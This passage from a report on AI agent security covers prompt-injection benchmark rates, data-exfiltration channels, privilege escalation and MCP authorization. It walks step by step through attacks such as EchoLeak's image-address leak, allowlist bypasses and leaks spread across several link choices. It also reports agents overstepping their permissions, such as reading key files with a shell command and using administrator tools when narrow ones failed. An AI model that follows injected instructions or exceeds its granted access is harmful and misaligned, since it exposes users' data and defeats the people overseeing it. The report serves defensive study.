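Later models have done better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This may be the benchmark on which Astra scored 8.5%, but differences in the attacks or safeguards could explain some of the gap. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark.

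The scenarios are not a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, and attackers will look for those the testers left out. Even with a random sample, zero out of 129 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 2.3% of situations being vulnerable.

Coding results are also hard to compare over time. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June card, gives rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8 under adaptive attack, with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.6 had scored 0% on coding four months earlier. The increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 seems more likely to reflect a harder test than a weaker model.

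### What a 1% rate means when attackers can try again

In one test against an attacker that adapted and combined several known techniques, Anthropic reported a success rate of 1%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that figure as a meaningful risk, and simple arithmetic supports the description. For *n* independent attempts at this rate, the earlier formula becomes 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

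| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

An attacker can send 300 emails at almost no cost. But real attempts are not independent, and measured success rates fall further below the formula's predictions as attempts add up. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for that older model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is close, but 99% after 100. The results for Opus 4.6 depart further from the formula. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts 86% within ten attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200.

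The likely reason is that some test cases are harder to attack than others. If 37% of the cases for Opus 4.5 were immune and each attempt on the others had a 7.5% chance of working, the expected success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit too, so this does not prove that 37% of the cases were immune, but it shows why a curve can flatten well below 100%.

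When the cases differ in difficulty, the formula overstates how often an attacker breaks into a randomly chosen case, but an attacker does not have to choose at random. If attacks always succeed in 1% of cases and never in the rest, the average success rate is still 1% and repetition adds nothing, but an attacker who finds one of the weak cases will succeed every time. An attacker can also reuse a text that works on one customer's agent against other customers, thousands of whom may run the same model in the same host.

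The expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the average success rate, whether or not the outcomes are independent. At a 1% rate, 10,000 hostile emails produce 100 successes on average. If the outcomes are related, the successes come in clusters, so an organization might see none for months and then have dozens of agents obey the same message in one afternoon.

### What people have observed outside laboratories

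Reports of injection "in the wild" can describe different events. A scanner may find a hostile instruction on a web page that no agent read. A filter may block one before it enters an agent's context. An agent may read the instruction and ignore it, or it may obey. The attack succeeds only if the agent obeys, and a later check may still prevent the harm. A rising count of detections could mean that attackers are more active or just that more people are scanning.

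The evidence for 2026 is clearer on preparation than on damage. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents in this way. This shows that they expect the attack to be profitable, but not how often it has been. According to Penligent, OpenAI said in its March 2026 guidance that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people, rather than crude commands to ignore previous instructions.

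Cross also cites an IBM estimate that breaches from prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. That figure doesn't show how many breaches there were, and it is difficult to attribute a breach to injection. The same article discusses EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without any action by the user. EchoLeak showed that a widely used product was open to attack, but not that criminals had attacked it.

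The shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. A successful injection uses valid credentials and permitted tools, and the agent may report that the task succeeded. If the attacker changed only a branch or a decision, the victim may mistake the result for an ordinary model error.

### Training, marking and classifiers

Three kinds of mitigation act on how the model reads. Training changes the model itself, marking changes how untrusted text appears in the input, and a classifier checks the text separately.

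In adversarial training, an automated attacker writes injections, the model tries to complete its task despite them, and the developer uses the results to adjust the model. OpenAI trains its models both to resist injections and to finish legitimate tasks, because a model trained only to resist can learn to treat everything it reads as an attack.

Training can also protect against attacks it did not include. In another OpenAI test, an agent with an ordinary browsing task could reach a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private data or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior, so these figures do not estimate rates in normal use. Training protects every host that uses the model and adds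 no extra step when the agent runs, but users depend entirely on the developer to do it.

**Marking untrusted text.** Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting, in which the host puts special boundaries around outside text or alters it in a regular way to help the model tell which words came from outside. This adds little overhead and works with an existing model, but the model can still follow instructions in the marked text. The host also has to know which text to mark. If it marks web pages but not the notes field in calendar events, an attacker can put instructions in the notes field.

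**Input classifiers**, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, are separate models that read incoming text and flag probable injections before the agent sees them. Filters that look for particular words are the weakest form. Natanzi and Tang call them fragile because an attacker can change the wording, formatting or language without changing the meaning. They recommend also checking the text's meaning and, afterward, the agent's actions.

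A classifier's detection rate is of little use without its false-alarm rate, because nearly all the text an agent reads is harmless. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and one message in 10,000 contains an injection. Out of a million messages, it catches 99 of the 100 injections and flags 9,999 harmless messages, so about 99% of its alarms are false. If the host blocks every flagged message, users lose thousands of legitimate ones. If it asks a person to review the flagged messages, that person will soon stop reading carefully.

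The shift toward social engineering makes classification even harder. A request for an assistant to send this month's invoice to a new address can be fraudulent or routine, and can be worded identically in both cases. A classifier given only the message can't tell which it is, because that depends on whether the supplier really moved.

Most published figures for safeguards measure several safeguards together, so they don't show how much a classifier contributes. Attackers who adapt to a particular setup can succeed far more often than standard tests suggest. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported attack success rates of 60 to 80% in a small sample, against a configuration where the rate had been 0.00% in a commissioned test of 72 scenarios with ten runs each.

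### Prevention or management

One reason to think nobody can fully prevent injection is that models receive instructions and data in the same sequence. As long as they do, resistance to injection is a learned tendency, and no finite test can show that a learned tendency has no exceptions. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved. Test results also support this view. In November 2026, the security vendor PromptArmor reported that attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark built on realistic business tasks, had succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such failures, but a single real success is enough to refute a claim of complete prevention.

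People who think the problem is manageable can accept all of this. Spam filters and fraud checks are imperfect too, and people still use email and credit cards. They care more that attack success rates are falling quickly. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the rate per attempt fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. On another benchmark, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute across 19 scenarios, *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports a rate for Mythos Preview of 0.1% after one attempt and still near zero after 100. At rates like these, many attackers would probably find it easier to deceive the user directly.

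The two sides disagree more about what kind of failures remain than about the rates. If the remaining failures are scattered and unpredictable, an attacker needs many attempts for each success, and a defender may notice them. Falling rates then make most attacks unprofitable. If the failures are systematic, an attacker can use a copy of the same host and model to find an attack that works reliably before sending anything to the victim. The first hostile message the victim receives may then succeed. The flattening curves and the results of adaptive testing both suggest that many failures are systematic, which favors the pessimists.

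Lower rates still help, since they make attackers search longer and stop careless ones altogether, but they don't make every use of an agent safe. A rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, and much too high for one that pays thousands of invoices unsupervised. In its March guidance, OpenAI likewise advises designing the system so that a successful manipulation can do little harm, rather than relying on recognizing every hostile input. Some designs go further and keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that plans its actions, so that safety no longer depends on how the model interprets that text.

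## Exfiltration: how private data leaves through permitted channels

An agent that obeys an injected instruction can leak private data only if it has access to that data and a way to send it where the attacker can see it. Willison (2025) gave this combination its common name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside.

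A single server can expose an agent to untrusted content, give it access to private data and let it send that data out. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, as well as private code, and it could publish proposed changes. Separate servers can provide the same combination. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes an agent that reads a customer's support ticket, collects logs from a data warehouse and uploads them to an outside address. The attacker can write only to the ticket system, so the attack relies on the agent's access to the other tools. The employee who connected these tools for everyday work may never have considered that together they could leak data.

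The trifecta describes theft by injection, but data can be stolen without injection too. Errico and colleagues also mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark whose own code secretly copied attackers on every message the server sent.

### What removing one condition achieves

An agent that moves a client's meeting and emails her about it might read an invitation whose notes contain an instruction to send a confidential email thread to a stranger. Removing any one of the three conditions stops this attack, but each removal has different drawbacks.

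| Condition removed | What changes | Effect on the attack | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent reads only items from approved senders | The hostile invitation never enters the context | Help with mail and invitations from anyone new |
| Private data | The agent cannot open the mailbox | The agent has no thread to send | The agent can't look up the client's address or past messages |
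| A way out | The agent writes drafts and the user sends them | The thread stays in a draft unless the user sends it | Some time on every message |

Approving senders is the least reliable of these defenses, since an attacker may take over an approved account, or the client may innocently forward somebody else's text. Blocking access to the mailbox still leaves the calendar exposed, which is also private. Limiting the agent to drafts sacrifices the least functionality here, and Willison also thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest condition to remove.

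But the user has to find every channel through which data can leave. This agent can still edit the meeting, and everyone on the invitation can read the meeting notes. If the attacker is on the invitation and the agent copies the email thread into the notes, it has leaked the thread without sending an email.

### The ways out

Microsoft (2025) lists images, clickable links, tool calls and covert channels as ways for data to leave. Links and images work because a web address can contain data. Websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so the owner of a site can read whatever the agent put in the address (OpenAI, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026).

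| Channel | Where the data travels | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Message | In the text or an attachment | The agent sends it, or the user approves it |
| Tool argument | In a search query, form field or other value | The agent calls the tool |
| Link | In the web address | Someone opens the link |
| Image | In the web address | The user's browser or the host loads the image, usually automatically |
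| Log | In a stored copy of a call or reply | The attacker gets access to the log |
| Shared file | In a document, code repository or calendar entry | The attacker opens the file |

A covert channel can use any action the attacker can observe. If the agent calls a tool when the answer to some question is yes and doesn't call it when the answer is no, the attacker learns one bit, even though the call contains no private text.

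Channels can also combine. In an attack on Microsoft Copilot Cowork that Willison describes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the agent could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but opening such a message could load an outside image and leak data through the image's address. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tracks planted secrets across nine output channels, including replies, messages, memory and logs.

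A company may see no trace of a leak of its data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. The request carrying the data out came from ChatGPT's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its computers could both miss it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

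### Why checking each call is not enough

In the meeting example, the user is allowed to read the mailbox and send email, so both the search and the send pass their permission checks. An unfamiliar recipient is also normal, because people often write to new addresses. The user would object to text from this thread going to this address, but neither check tests for that.

If the thread came from one server and is sent out through another, the second server can't determine where the text came from. Niu and colleagues point out that the agents they studied use one shared set of credentials for outgoing calls, whatever source prompted them. The host has access to both calls, but a list of permitted tools doesn't specify which combinations to refuse. To identify those, the host would need to track where data came from, for example with data-flow labels.

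OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends reviewing tools in combination for this reason. The guide also warns that requiring approval to send does not undo an earlier read of sensitive data. Once that data is in the agent's context, it may leave by another permitted path.

Private data can leak through permitted channels without an attacker. Errico and colleagues describe agents that make valid calls and follow the available policies, yet expose secrets while debugging or send personal data somewhere it should not go. These leaks involve no hostile instructions, so a defense that looks only for such instructions would miss them.

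### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is one of the best-documented examples of the whole chain. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, discovered it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. It could not send email by itself, so the data left through the answer it displayed.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the researchers' own account. In outline, the attack worked as follows:

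1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about something else, and Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put private data into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, and the request carried the data to the attacker.

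The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the files and messages it had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organization.

Several safeguards failed in turn. A classifier meant to catch injections missed the email, which read like ordinary instructions to an employee. A filter that removed outside links recognized only some ways of writing them. The last safeguard was a content security policy, a rule that tells the browser which sites it may load from. It blocked unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside content on request, and the data left through that service.

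Ravia considers the central failure to be a "scope violation", in which text from outside the organization led the model to use data from inside it. That fairly describes what went wrong in the model, though Aim also developed a product to detect such violations and so had an interest in the diagnosis. The controls on outgoing requests failed too. If they had worked, the attacker would have received nothing even if Copilot had followed the email's instructions.

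Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 that required no action from customers, and public disclosure followed on June 11. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began removing certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content. The patches reportedly also added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. The paper relies only on public material, so its account of the repair is less certain than its account of the attack.

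SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft's disclosure, nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild. Microsoft ran the service and was probably better placed to check than any customer, but this is still the vendor's own finding.

Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database also rate its severity differently, at 9.3 and 7.5 out of 10, though both records describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges or user interaction.

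### Leaks in small pieces

Exfiltration is often partial, and the agent's task requires some disclosure. When the agent tells the client that Friday works, it reveals that the user is free on Friday, as the user intended. A rule against sending any calendar data would block this message, but a rule allowing it would let the agent send the whole calendar.

Private data can also leak through a series of small disclosures. An agent that follows one of 26 links reveals up to log₂ 26 (about 4.7) bits through its choice. A six-digit code contains log₂ 1,000,000 (about 19.9) bits, so five such choices could reveal the whole code, and each request would look like ordinary browsing.

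Ayush Paul demonstrated a leak of this kind in Claude's web-fetching tool, and Willison discussed the demonstration in July 2026. The tool could open addresses from the user or from search results, and links on pages it had already fetched, but not addresses the model had made up. A hostile site learned the user's name, home city and employer piece by piece from which of the site's links the agent chose to open. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

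When private data leaks in fragments across several requests, a check on each request would have to judge one fragment alone, although the harm depends on all of them. Reddy and Gujral suggest limiting the rate of requests and flagging unusual ones, which would at least slow such a leak. But the amount of data is a poor guide to the harm, since leaking a six-digit code that opens a bank account does more harm than leaking a hundred pages of newsletters.

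Partial leaks also make the attack success rate harder to measure. Testers have to decide in advance whether an attack that obtains the user's name but not their employer counts as a success. Planted secrets make scoring easier, but a scorer that searches for the exact secret will probably miss a paraphrase or a leak of a few bits.

### Limits on outgoing destinations

According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed exfiltration flaws by blocking the channel through which data leaves. This makes sense because software can block a request whether or not an injection has changed the model's behavior. Microsoft calls such measures deterministic, meaning that they guarantee a particular attack will fail, while classifiers and training only make the attack less likely to succeed. However, the guarantee covers only the blocked channel.

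The simplest version is a list of approved sites. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* recalls that Microsoft used a content security policy to block the loading of images in Bing Chat in May 2023. EchoLeak later showed that data can still leave through an approved destination, and Willison's notes contain three more examples:

- In Salesforce's Agentforce, the registration of one approved domain had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received the data.
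- The default list in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a site where anyone can collect incoming requests.
- Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, where an attacker with an account could receive the user's files.

In the Cowork case, the list correctly named the company running the service but did not specify whose account would receive the data. Restricting uploads to the user's own account would have been safer. Salesforce corrected its list and stopped its agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

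OpenAI gives two more reasons not to rely on lists of trusted sites. A trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. ChatGPT instead loads a page or image automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. An address the agent has just built from private data is unlikely to pass this check. For unverified addresses, the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the warning can show the user what data would be sent.

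This check prevents an agent from putting a whole document in a web address, but the agent's choice between two public pages can still reveal one bit of private data. The check also applies only when the agent fetches a web address, so messages and shared files need their own limits.

Since June 2026, ChatGPT has had a stricter option for people at higher risk, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. It restricts browsing to cached pages, so the agent can read a page without contacting the page's owner. The mode also disables deep research and agent mode, which is a major loss for someone who uses ChatGPT mainly as an agent, and ChatGPT may not show images in its replies. Injections can still distort an answer, and data may still leave through connected apps. In managed workspaces, administrators have to decide which apps to allow. The mode does not affect network access in Codex.

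Willison welcomed the mode but drew an uncomfortable conclusion from it, that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

### Keeping credentials out of the context

The host can keep passwords and access keys in a separate credential manager, so the model never reads them and cannot repeat them. The manager issues a short-lived token for a particular service. The model writes the request, and other software attaches the token. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends this arrangement. If a token leaks anyway, its short life limits the damage, but it still works until it expires or someone revokes it.

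This protects the credential but not the data it gives access to. EchoLeak worked without anyone's password, because Copilot already had permission to read the files. The agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. In the Antigravity attack, the file-reading tools would not open a file of access keys, so the agent read it with a shell command. Willison therefore advises giving coding agents keys only for test accounts with strict spending limits.

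The attack on Copilot Cowork could leak OneDrive download links that let anyone who has them download the file without a further login. These links act as credentials but don't look like them, so removing passwords from the context would not have helped.

### Scanning outputs for secrets

A scanner checks what the agent is about to display or send and blocks or redacts anything that looks secret. It works best on data with a recognizable format, such as access keys and card numbers. Reddy and Gujral also suggest flagging unusually long replies and random-looking text, which may be encoded data.

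Most confidential information has no fixed format that a scanner can recognize. "We will accept the lower offer" could be worth millions to the other side in a negotiation, but a scanner would treat it as an ordinary sentence. An agent can also summarize, translate or split up a secret, and a scanner that checks one message at a time may miss every fragment. A stricter scanner will block more legitimate mail.

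The scan has to happen before the host displays an answer, because an image can leak data as soon as the browser tries to load it. A scanner on the company's own network would not see a request that leaves from the AI provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak. Reddy and Gujral expect monitoring of outgoing data to fail against EchoLeak's final step, though their comparison of mitigations is theoretical.

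### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

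Property C is broader than Willison's third condition. It includes deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule also addresses harm other than exfiltration. A person or another reliable check has to supervise any agent that needs all three properties.

Meta applies the rule to a travel assistant that searches the web (A) and has access to the user's private details (B). Meta therefore restricts C. The user confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has built itself.

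An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens private files. This would suit an agent that writes an internal report, but not the meeting agent, which must email the client as its last step.

Human approval is the weakest part of the rule in practice. Meta itself warns that users may confirm a request blindly, and an Anthropic study quoted by Willison measured how often this happens. During each session, the testers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid participants refused it. Anthropic calculated that Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides instead of the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands. The participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own data, and Anthropic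 was evaluating its own product, but the gap is very large. Still, wunderwuzzi's attacks on auto mode suggest that a determined attacker could get more than the remaining 11% through.

The rule counts how many properties an agent has but doesn't account for the extent of each. An agent that can read one private file and one that can read an entire mailbox both have property B, although the second can leak far more. Meta therefore presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its current task needs.

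Developers can also miscount, for instance by forgetting that tool descriptions are untrusted text too. A new session is a fresh start only if nothing carries over. If the agent saves a note while reading a malicious page and loads that note the next day alongside private files, the second session also has property A.

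## Privilege escalation: how an agent's authority is borrowed or exceeded

In privilege escalation, an agent acts with more authority than the user or task called for, and an attacker benefits. The attacker often doesn't need to break into anything, because the agent already has the authority. The extent of an agent's access, which Meta's Rule of Two leaves out, matters most in this category.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program that has it, the deputy, to do it for them. An agent that obeys instructions injected into an email is a confused deputy, because it has access to the mailbox and the email's sender doesn't. Sometimes an ordinary question can cause the same problem without any injection.

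### One broad token for many users

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from the document store. The assistant serves everyone with one token, a string that a service accepts as proof of permission, which opens every folder. Ben, a contractor who may read only one project folder, asks the assistant what the head of sales earns.

1. The host checks Ben's login, which is valid.
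2. The model requests a search for the salary.
3. The host sends the search with the assistant's token.
4. The document store checks the token, which covers every folder, and returns the salary file.
5. The assistant answers Ben, and the store's log records a search by the assistant.

Every check passed, but none tested whether Ben was allowed to access the file. The token has to cover whatever any user might need, so each user can in effect access everything that any of them can. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes the same arrangement with a company's source code, and points out that someone who takes over one employee's account also gains the agent's access. The company could instruct the model to respect each person's access rights, but this works only if the model has accurate information about those rights and always follows the instruction.

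### Four ways to gain authority

Ben benefited from permissions that were too broad. Attackers can also gain authority in three other ways, and a different check fails in each.

| Route | Whose authority the attacker gains | Why the usual check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions that are too broad | The agent's | The agent's token covers the request |
| A token passed on to another service | The token holder's | The other service accepts a token meant for somewhere else |
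| Reading that leads to a write | An automated job's | The agent may start the job, and the job may make changes |
| Extension code | The host's | The operating system treats the extension as the user's own program |

An agent often gets broad permissions from the environment it runs in, and nobody may have chosen them deliberately. A coding agent needs a command line to run tests, but any command it runs can also read the access keys stored in the same environment. Goel tested an agent built on GPT-5.1 in four situations, ten times each. The agent used the command line when simple file tools would have done in 40% of runs, and secrets in its environment were exposed in 100%. With ten runs, the 40% figure is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

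Forwarding a client's token to another service is a mistake by the server's developer. For example, an MCP server that produces reports might need figures from a billing service, and the easy way to get them is to forward the client's token. If the billing service accepts it, the caller can avoid limits that the report server would have applied, and the billing log may record the wrong party. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this. The report server must reject any token meant for another service and get its own token for billing.

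A similar confusion can affect an MCP server that acts as a proxy for another company's service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a service that identifies the proxy by one fixed ID and stores the user's approval of it. When an attacker's client makes a request through the same proxy, the service may skip the approval screen. The proxy must therefore ask for the user's consent separately for each client.

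An agent that reads untrusted text can be led to change other systems if it can start automated jobs. Goel's example is a development agent that reads proposed code changes and can trigger the jobs that build and release software. These jobs have production credentials, although the agent's own sandbox does not. Comments in a proposed change lead the agent to start a job that deploys to production without proper approval. The attacker only needs to be able to propose a change. A review of the agent's own credentials would miss this problem.

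Extension code can misuse the user's authority without influencing the model, so even a model that resists every injection can't prevent this. A local MCP server is a program on the user's computer, and unless the host confines it, it runs with the same rights as the client that started it. A server that offers only a weather tool could still read the user's files. Model Context Protocol requires hosts with one-click installation to show the full command and get approval before running it, and recommends a sandbox.

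### How often agents choose a stronger tool than they need

Agents also overreach without any attacker. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 simulated scenarios, each with a user request and six tools. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, and each could do the job alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool was sufficient.

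The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as an unavailable service, and a second call worked. The broad tools worked immediately. The researchers counted a scenario as a failure if, within five turns, the agent used a broad tool before it had tried all three narrow ones. In one case, an agent tried to enroll a student in a course, but the enrollment service was briefly unreachable. The agent could have retried or used another enrollment tool. Instead, it used an administrator's tool that bypassed the normal constraints.

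The overall rates below combine the results for five types of risk, two of which also have their own columns.

| Model | All scenarios | Administrator-level authority | Wider scope than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
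| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

Tool errors caused much of the overreach. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 of the 544 scenarios. It turned to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. Since every narrow tool failed on its first call, the rates probably overstate how often agents overreach when their tools work normally. The leading companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

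Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a separate test of harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's use of such tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because enrolling a student is a harmless request, so the model has no reason to refuse it and must instead learn which tool to use.

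None of this is privilege escalation in the strict sense, because no attacker benefits, but it does make an attacker's job easier. If an agent uses an administrator's tool whenever the ordinary one fails, an attacker may only have to cause that failure to get the agent to use the administrator's tool.

### How MCP authorization works after July 2026

MCP builds its authorization on OAuth, an established standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. It involves the client inside the host, the MCP server that holds the data, and an authorization server that signs users in and issues tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the process for servers that clients reach over the web. Suppose a host connects to a calendar server for the first time:

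1. The client sends a request without a token. The calendar server refuses it, and its reply tells the client where to find a document about the server. The reply should also list the scopes the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as reading events.
2. The client reads the document, which names the authorization servers that the calendar server trusts, and looks up how to use one of them.
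3. The client identifies itself, preferably with a web address where the authorization server can read a description of it. The two sides can also arrange an identity in advance. An older method, automatic registration, still works, but the July revision deprecated it.
4. The client opens the user's browser, asks for particular scopes and names the calendar server as the place where it will use the token. It also creates a secret, sends only a hash of it, and records which authorization server it expects to answer.
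5. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server returns a temporary code and should include its own identity.
6. The client compares that identity with the one it recorded, and must stop if they differ.
7. The client exchanges the code and the secret for a token. Someone who had intercepted only the code could not do this.
8. The client sends the token with every request. The calendar server must check each time that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this calendar server.
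9. If a later call needs more permission, the calendar server should refuse it and name the missing scope. The client can then ask for a new token and retry.

The June 2025 version already included the requirement to name the target server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The main addition in July 2026 is the identity check in step 6, which is meant to stop an attacker who runs one authorization server from tricking the client into sending it a code that an honest one issued. The secret doesn't prevent this, because the client would send it to the attacker along with the code. The attack is a greater concern for MCP because one client usually deals with many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The check works only if the honest authorization server includes its identity, which the specification recommends but does not yet require.

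Two rules make it hard to keep permissions narrow. If the calendar server doesn't list the required scopes in step 1, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. In step 9, the client should ask for the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. Permissions can then only grow, so a client that once needed to delete an event may keep that permission for months while it only reads events.

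These rules apply only to servers that use authorization, which is optional. Servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the host should instead take their credentials from their environment. Completing all nine steps correctly shows only that the user once agreed to this kind of access. Dissanayaka (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the agent may act hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never imagined.

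### Did the revision shift the burden to developers?

Since the July revision removed sessions, the model has carried a server's identifiers, or handles, from one call to the next. Critics argue that this leaves developers to build protections that used to be part of the protocol. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, warned before the release that attackers could guess or alter handles to take over another user's work. They also noted that clients can attach unsigned metadata to their messages, so a server that accepted a claim of administrator rights in that metadata would grant those rights to anyone. Kale (2026) goes further in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, claiming that a handle read or planted through injection is itself a valid credential.

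The protocol's developers reply that sessions never provided much protection. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) shows that hosts defined sessions differently. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one while they were open. Session identifiers could also leak. The session manager in the official Python SDK didn't check that the person presenting an identifier had created the session, so any other logged-in user who obtained the identifier could take over the session.

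Alexander also reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, of which 90.0% never referred to session identifiers in their own code, 2.5% used them to store application data, and 0.5% used them in authorization. These percentages describe published code, not how much each server is used, so a few large services could matter more than hundreds of small ones. Still, few developers seem to have lost a protection they relied on.

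Kale's claim is true of a badly built server. Under the specification, a server that uses authorization should tie each handle to the user who created it. If Ben copies a colleague's handle from a chat log, such a server refuses him. A server without authorization can check only the handle, so anyone who has it gets in. Alexander recommends long random handles that expire. These are hard to guess, but that doesn't help if one leaks. Handles are also more likely to leak than session identifiers were, because they appear in the conversation. Kale cites an April 2026 scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet, but the scan doesn't show how many lacked authorization.

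Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, objects to another change, the retirement of Roots, a feature clients used to tell servers which folders they should work in. Pik writes that the feature no longer exists, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it remains fully functional for at least twelve months. Pik's most striking example is an agent that opened 340 unrelated files, some containing passwords, while preparing a usage report. That happened before the revision, so it is better evidence against broad permissions than against the new version.

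Most of these critics work for companies that sell security products for agents. Descope, which sells login and authorization services, disagrees with them and says authorization remains mostly the same. The critics are right that developers now have to check every handle themselves. But developers already needed to check every request, and sessions did little to protect those who didn't.

### What narrower credentials can and cannot stop

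A narrowly scoped token limits what an attacker can do, even one who completely controls the model. If the agent's token permits only reading the calendar, the calendar server will reject a request to delete an event, however convincing the injected instruction was. But the attacker can still misuse whatever the token permits. A short token lifetime does little against an attacker who acts through the agent, because the host keeps renewing the token for as long as the agent needs it.

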